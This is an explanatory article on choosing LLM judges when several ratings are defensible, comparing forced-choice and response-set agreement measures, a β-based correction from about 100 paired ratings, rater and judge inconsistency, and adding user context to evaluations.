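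Judge A's forced choices match people's exactly, so a comparison of forced choices puts it first. Judge B is slightly off, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. But Judge B finds the same options defensible as people do, and differs only in which one it picks when it has to choose. Its error on response sets is zero, while Judge A's is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. (The appendix in an earlier version gives 0.01 because it lists Judge A's 100% as 60%. The ranking is the same either way.)

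Whether the swap matters depends on how the ratings are used. Suppose a filter blocks a reply when at least 70% of people would consider "unacceptable" a reasonable rating. Here 60% would, so the filter should let the reply through. It does with Judge B, but it blocks the reply with Judge A. If the threshold is 50%, the filter should block the reply, and it does with either judge.

The developer has to choose that threshold. Guerdan and colleagues present this as an advantage in the notes accompanying their code, because it makes the decision explicit. A children's site might block a comment that 20% of raters could reasonably call toxic, while a forum for political argument might block it only at 70%. Both could use the same ratings. A majority vote also implies a threshold, but few developers who use one have consciously chosen it.

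### How often the usual measures pick a worse judge

The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks include judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is fluent or relevant, whether a claim is faithful to an article and whether one sentence follows from another. For each measure of agreement, the researchers picked the highest-scoring judge and tested it in two practical uses, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have a property such as toxicity.

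Guerdan and colleagues report that judges picked using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets. In one comparison, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth when the researchers ranked the judges by forced choice.

In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. One forced-choice measure instead selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate was 28 percentage points further off. But the usual procedure worked on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where a standard measure of agreement selected the same judge as the practical test did.

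In a further experiment with 50 simulated judges, all the measures performed about equally well if people and judges leaned the same way when torn between two options. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions, measures based on the majority's choice did badly. In one case, these measures gave four judges equal scores, although only one of the four was the best at the practical task.

The study's largest weakness is that it collected no response sets from people. The existing human ratings for the 11 tasks were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing information with a parameter β, the probability that someone who picked the negative option would also have considered the positive one reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters call a summary faithful and 40% call it unfaithful. If β is 0.3, the share who consider "faithful" defensible is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 72%.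 With a threshold of 70%, the summary now counts as faithful, whereas the forced choices alone would have put it below the threshold.

The researchers took a range of values for β from the judges, because the models had rated everything both ways. These values varied widely between models, from 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency. This is good evidence that judges resolve doubts differently, but it doesn't show where people fall in that range. Even at low values of β, the standard measures led to worse choices of judge. The best measure based on forced choices stayed close to the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. So if people rarely see a second defensible option, a developer could get most of the benefit by comparing the full distribution of forced choices instead of the majority's pick.

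For toxicity, the researchers deliberately sampled comments on which raters had disagreed, so indeterminacy looks more common than it would in an ordinary batch. Three of the tasks had only three human ratings per item, so the share of raters choosing an option could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The researchers warn that one to three ratings are too few to capture how people's views are distributed.

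### A hundred extra ratings

A developer who already has thousands of forced choices can correct them instead of collecting all the ratings again. This takes a small set of paired ratings, in which the same person gives both a forced choice and a response set. The developer uses the pairs to estimate β and then corrects the rest of the data. About 100 pairs were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets, though one appendix mentions 200, or one for each item.

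A hundred pairs are usually enough. If 40 of the 100 raters pick "unfaithful" and 12 of those also mark "faithful", the estimate of β is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.07. Because β applies only to the raters who picked "unfaithful", an error of 0.07 moves the corrected share by less than 3 percentage points for a summary that 40% of people call unfaithful. An error of that size seldom changes which judge comes first.

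The shortcut assumes that β is the same for every item in a task, which is doubtful. A rater who calls a summary unfaithful because it names the wrong winner of an election is unlikely to think "faithful" is also reasonable, while a rater who objects to a rounded figure may well think so. Correcting with a single average would make the blatant error look more defensible than it is and the rounded figure less so. The simulation used one value of β per task, so it couldn't show how much this matters. The experiment's paired ratings were also simulated, so the figure of 100 still needs to be tested with real raters.

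### When raters mark too much

Raters might mark both options on every item, because doing so is quick and nobody can call it wrong. If they all did, the response sets would contain no information, and a judge that did the same would get a perfect score.

In the notes to their code, Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a choice hides the uncertainty rather than removing it, and that the developer can control how to resolve it by setting the threshold. This is right when raters are honestly unsure, but it doesn't help when they mark both options carelessly. If every item is at 100% for both options, no threshold can separate a good summary from one that names the wrong winner, whereas forced choices would have separated them easily. Collecting both kinds of rating, at least for some items, therefore guards against careless marking as well as helping to estimate β. Another safeguard is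 to mix in items with an obvious answer and see which raters mark both options.

The instructions also affect how many options people mark. In the study's response-set prompts, the judge had to select all options that "could reasonably apply". For summaries, it also had to consider different plausible interpretations of the criteria. People told to look for other interpretations will probably find some and mark more options as a result. A stricter instruction, such as marking an option only if you would defend it to a colleague, might produce smaller sets and a different ranking of judges.

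Some raters mark both options because they don't know the answer. The question of whether an article supports a claim usually has one right answer, but a rater who skimmed the article may mark both "supported" and "not supported". In the data, this looks the same as a case where both ratings are correct. If it were treated that way, a judge's factual errors would be accepted as correct. Response sets are therefore safer for questions such as whether a summary is relevant than for questions that a careful reader could settle.

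In simulations of random rater mistakes, the ranking of judges by response sets hardly changed even when raters often marked the wrong options, because the mistakes lowered the scores of good and bad judges alike. Estimates of how many outputs have a property were less robust, particularly when the mistakes were all in the same direction.

However, the simulated judges didn't share the raters' mistakes, and a real judge might. Suppose hurried raters mark "helpful" for anything long and well formatted. A judge with the same habit would match them better than a judge that read the answers properly, despite being the worse judge. Under the paper's mathematics, the ranking is reliable only if the raters' errors don't favour the weaker judge by enough to outweigh its real disadvantage.

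### Why raters disagree

All this assumes that much of the disagreement among raters is legitimate. If it were mostly carelessness, a majority vote would be a sensible way to remove it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which people disagreed about which of two chatbot replies was better, and sorted the causes into four broad groups: unclear requests, the style of the reply, refusals to answer, and rater error. Most of the disagreements were not due to error. The paper also found that judge models tend to pick a winner even when people's preferences diverge.

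Of those four causes, only style is mainly a matter of taste. If one rater likes bullet points and another likes paragraphs, no further information will make them agree. With an unclear request, two raters may have identical tastes and still disagree because each imagined a different user. The developer can address this second kind of disagreement before rating begins.

Judges also disagree with themselves, which is a separate problem. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models score the same replies ten times each. Even the steadiest gave their own most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some managed 40% to 50%. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the better of two replies a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%, so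 more than 40% of pairs were ties. ("Better" here means the reply that GPT-4 preferred.)

One proposed remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of drawing one at random. If the judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 60% and a score of 5 a probability of 40%, the reply always gets 4.4. This removes the randomness and most ties, and it generally matched or improved on ordinary scoring.

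However, the average is a poor summary when the request has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a blunt reply deserves a 5 if the user wanted frank criticism and a 1 if the user wanted encouragement. A judge that assigns equal probability to the two readings would consistently give it a 3, the score for a mediocre reply, even though the reply isn't mediocre under either reading. It would be better to report both scores and state which reading each one assumes.

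### Supplying the missing context

*Contextualized Evaluations* gives evaluators invented details about the person asking. The paper argues that judgements of quality can be arbitrary without such context, and many questions in the benchmarks it examined lack it.

A reply to its question "Is coffee good for you?" might recommend several cups a day. A rater who pictures a healthy adult may find the reply acceptable, and one who pictures a pregnant woman may not. A response set would record that both ratings are defensible. If the evaluator instead learns that the user is pregnant, raters have much less to disagree about, and the reply can fail for a reason the developer can act on.

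Context can't settle every disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More facts about the user help with ambiguity, but someone who doesn't know what counts as a stereotype will be no wiser for learning the user's age. That calls for a better definition. The remedy thus depends on why two ratings seem defensible:

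| Why two ratings seem defensible | Example | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The reply about coffee | Say who is asking, or rate it for several kinds of user |
| A vague criterion | "Does this text contain a stereotype?" | Define the term and give borderline examples |
| Different tastes or values | Bullet points or paragraphs | Collect response sets and choose a threshold |
| The rater doesn't know | A claim about a long article | Give the rater more time, or find an expert |
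| The judge is unsteady | A score that changes between runs | Repeat the rating or average the probabilities |

Invented context has drawbacks. If the chatbot was never told that the user was pregnant, failing its reply for not suiting a pregnant user is the same mistake as scoring a research report against a full query that the agent never saw. The evaluation is fair if the chatbot gets the same context, or if the aim is to find out which users its default answers serve. *Contextualized Evaluations* uses replies written without context for the second purpose, to study bias in default answers. The overall score also depends on which users the developer invents. If they were ten athletes and one patient, the score would overstate how well the chatbot's health advice suits a hospital.

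Adding context works best when a few facts about the user would determine the right rating and the developer knows roughly who the users are. Response sets are more useful when informed people would still disagree after learning those facts. They also help when the developer can't tell in advance which facts are missing, because a high share of raters marking both options shows which items to check.

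Developers should check the rubric before accepting a wide response set. If 80% of raters mark both "helpful" and "unhelpful" for a typical reply, the rubric probably doesn't define "helpful", and a developer who accepts both ratings would let nearly every reply pass. Guerdan and colleagues recommend clarifying the instructions first, then using response sets for the indeterminacy that remains. In their simulations, clear instructions also saved work, since one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on an underspecified one.

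Adding a "maybe" option, their simplest way to specify a task fully, lets raters record that both ratings are defensible. It doesn't make the instructions clearer in this sense, because the developer still has to decide what should happen to a reply that most people rate "maybe".

A rubric can also be too exact. A rule that a helpful answer has at most 100 words would make raters agree almost perfectly, but it would fail every good answer of 120 words. An automated judge that enforced the rule would agree closely with the raters because they had to apply the same rule.
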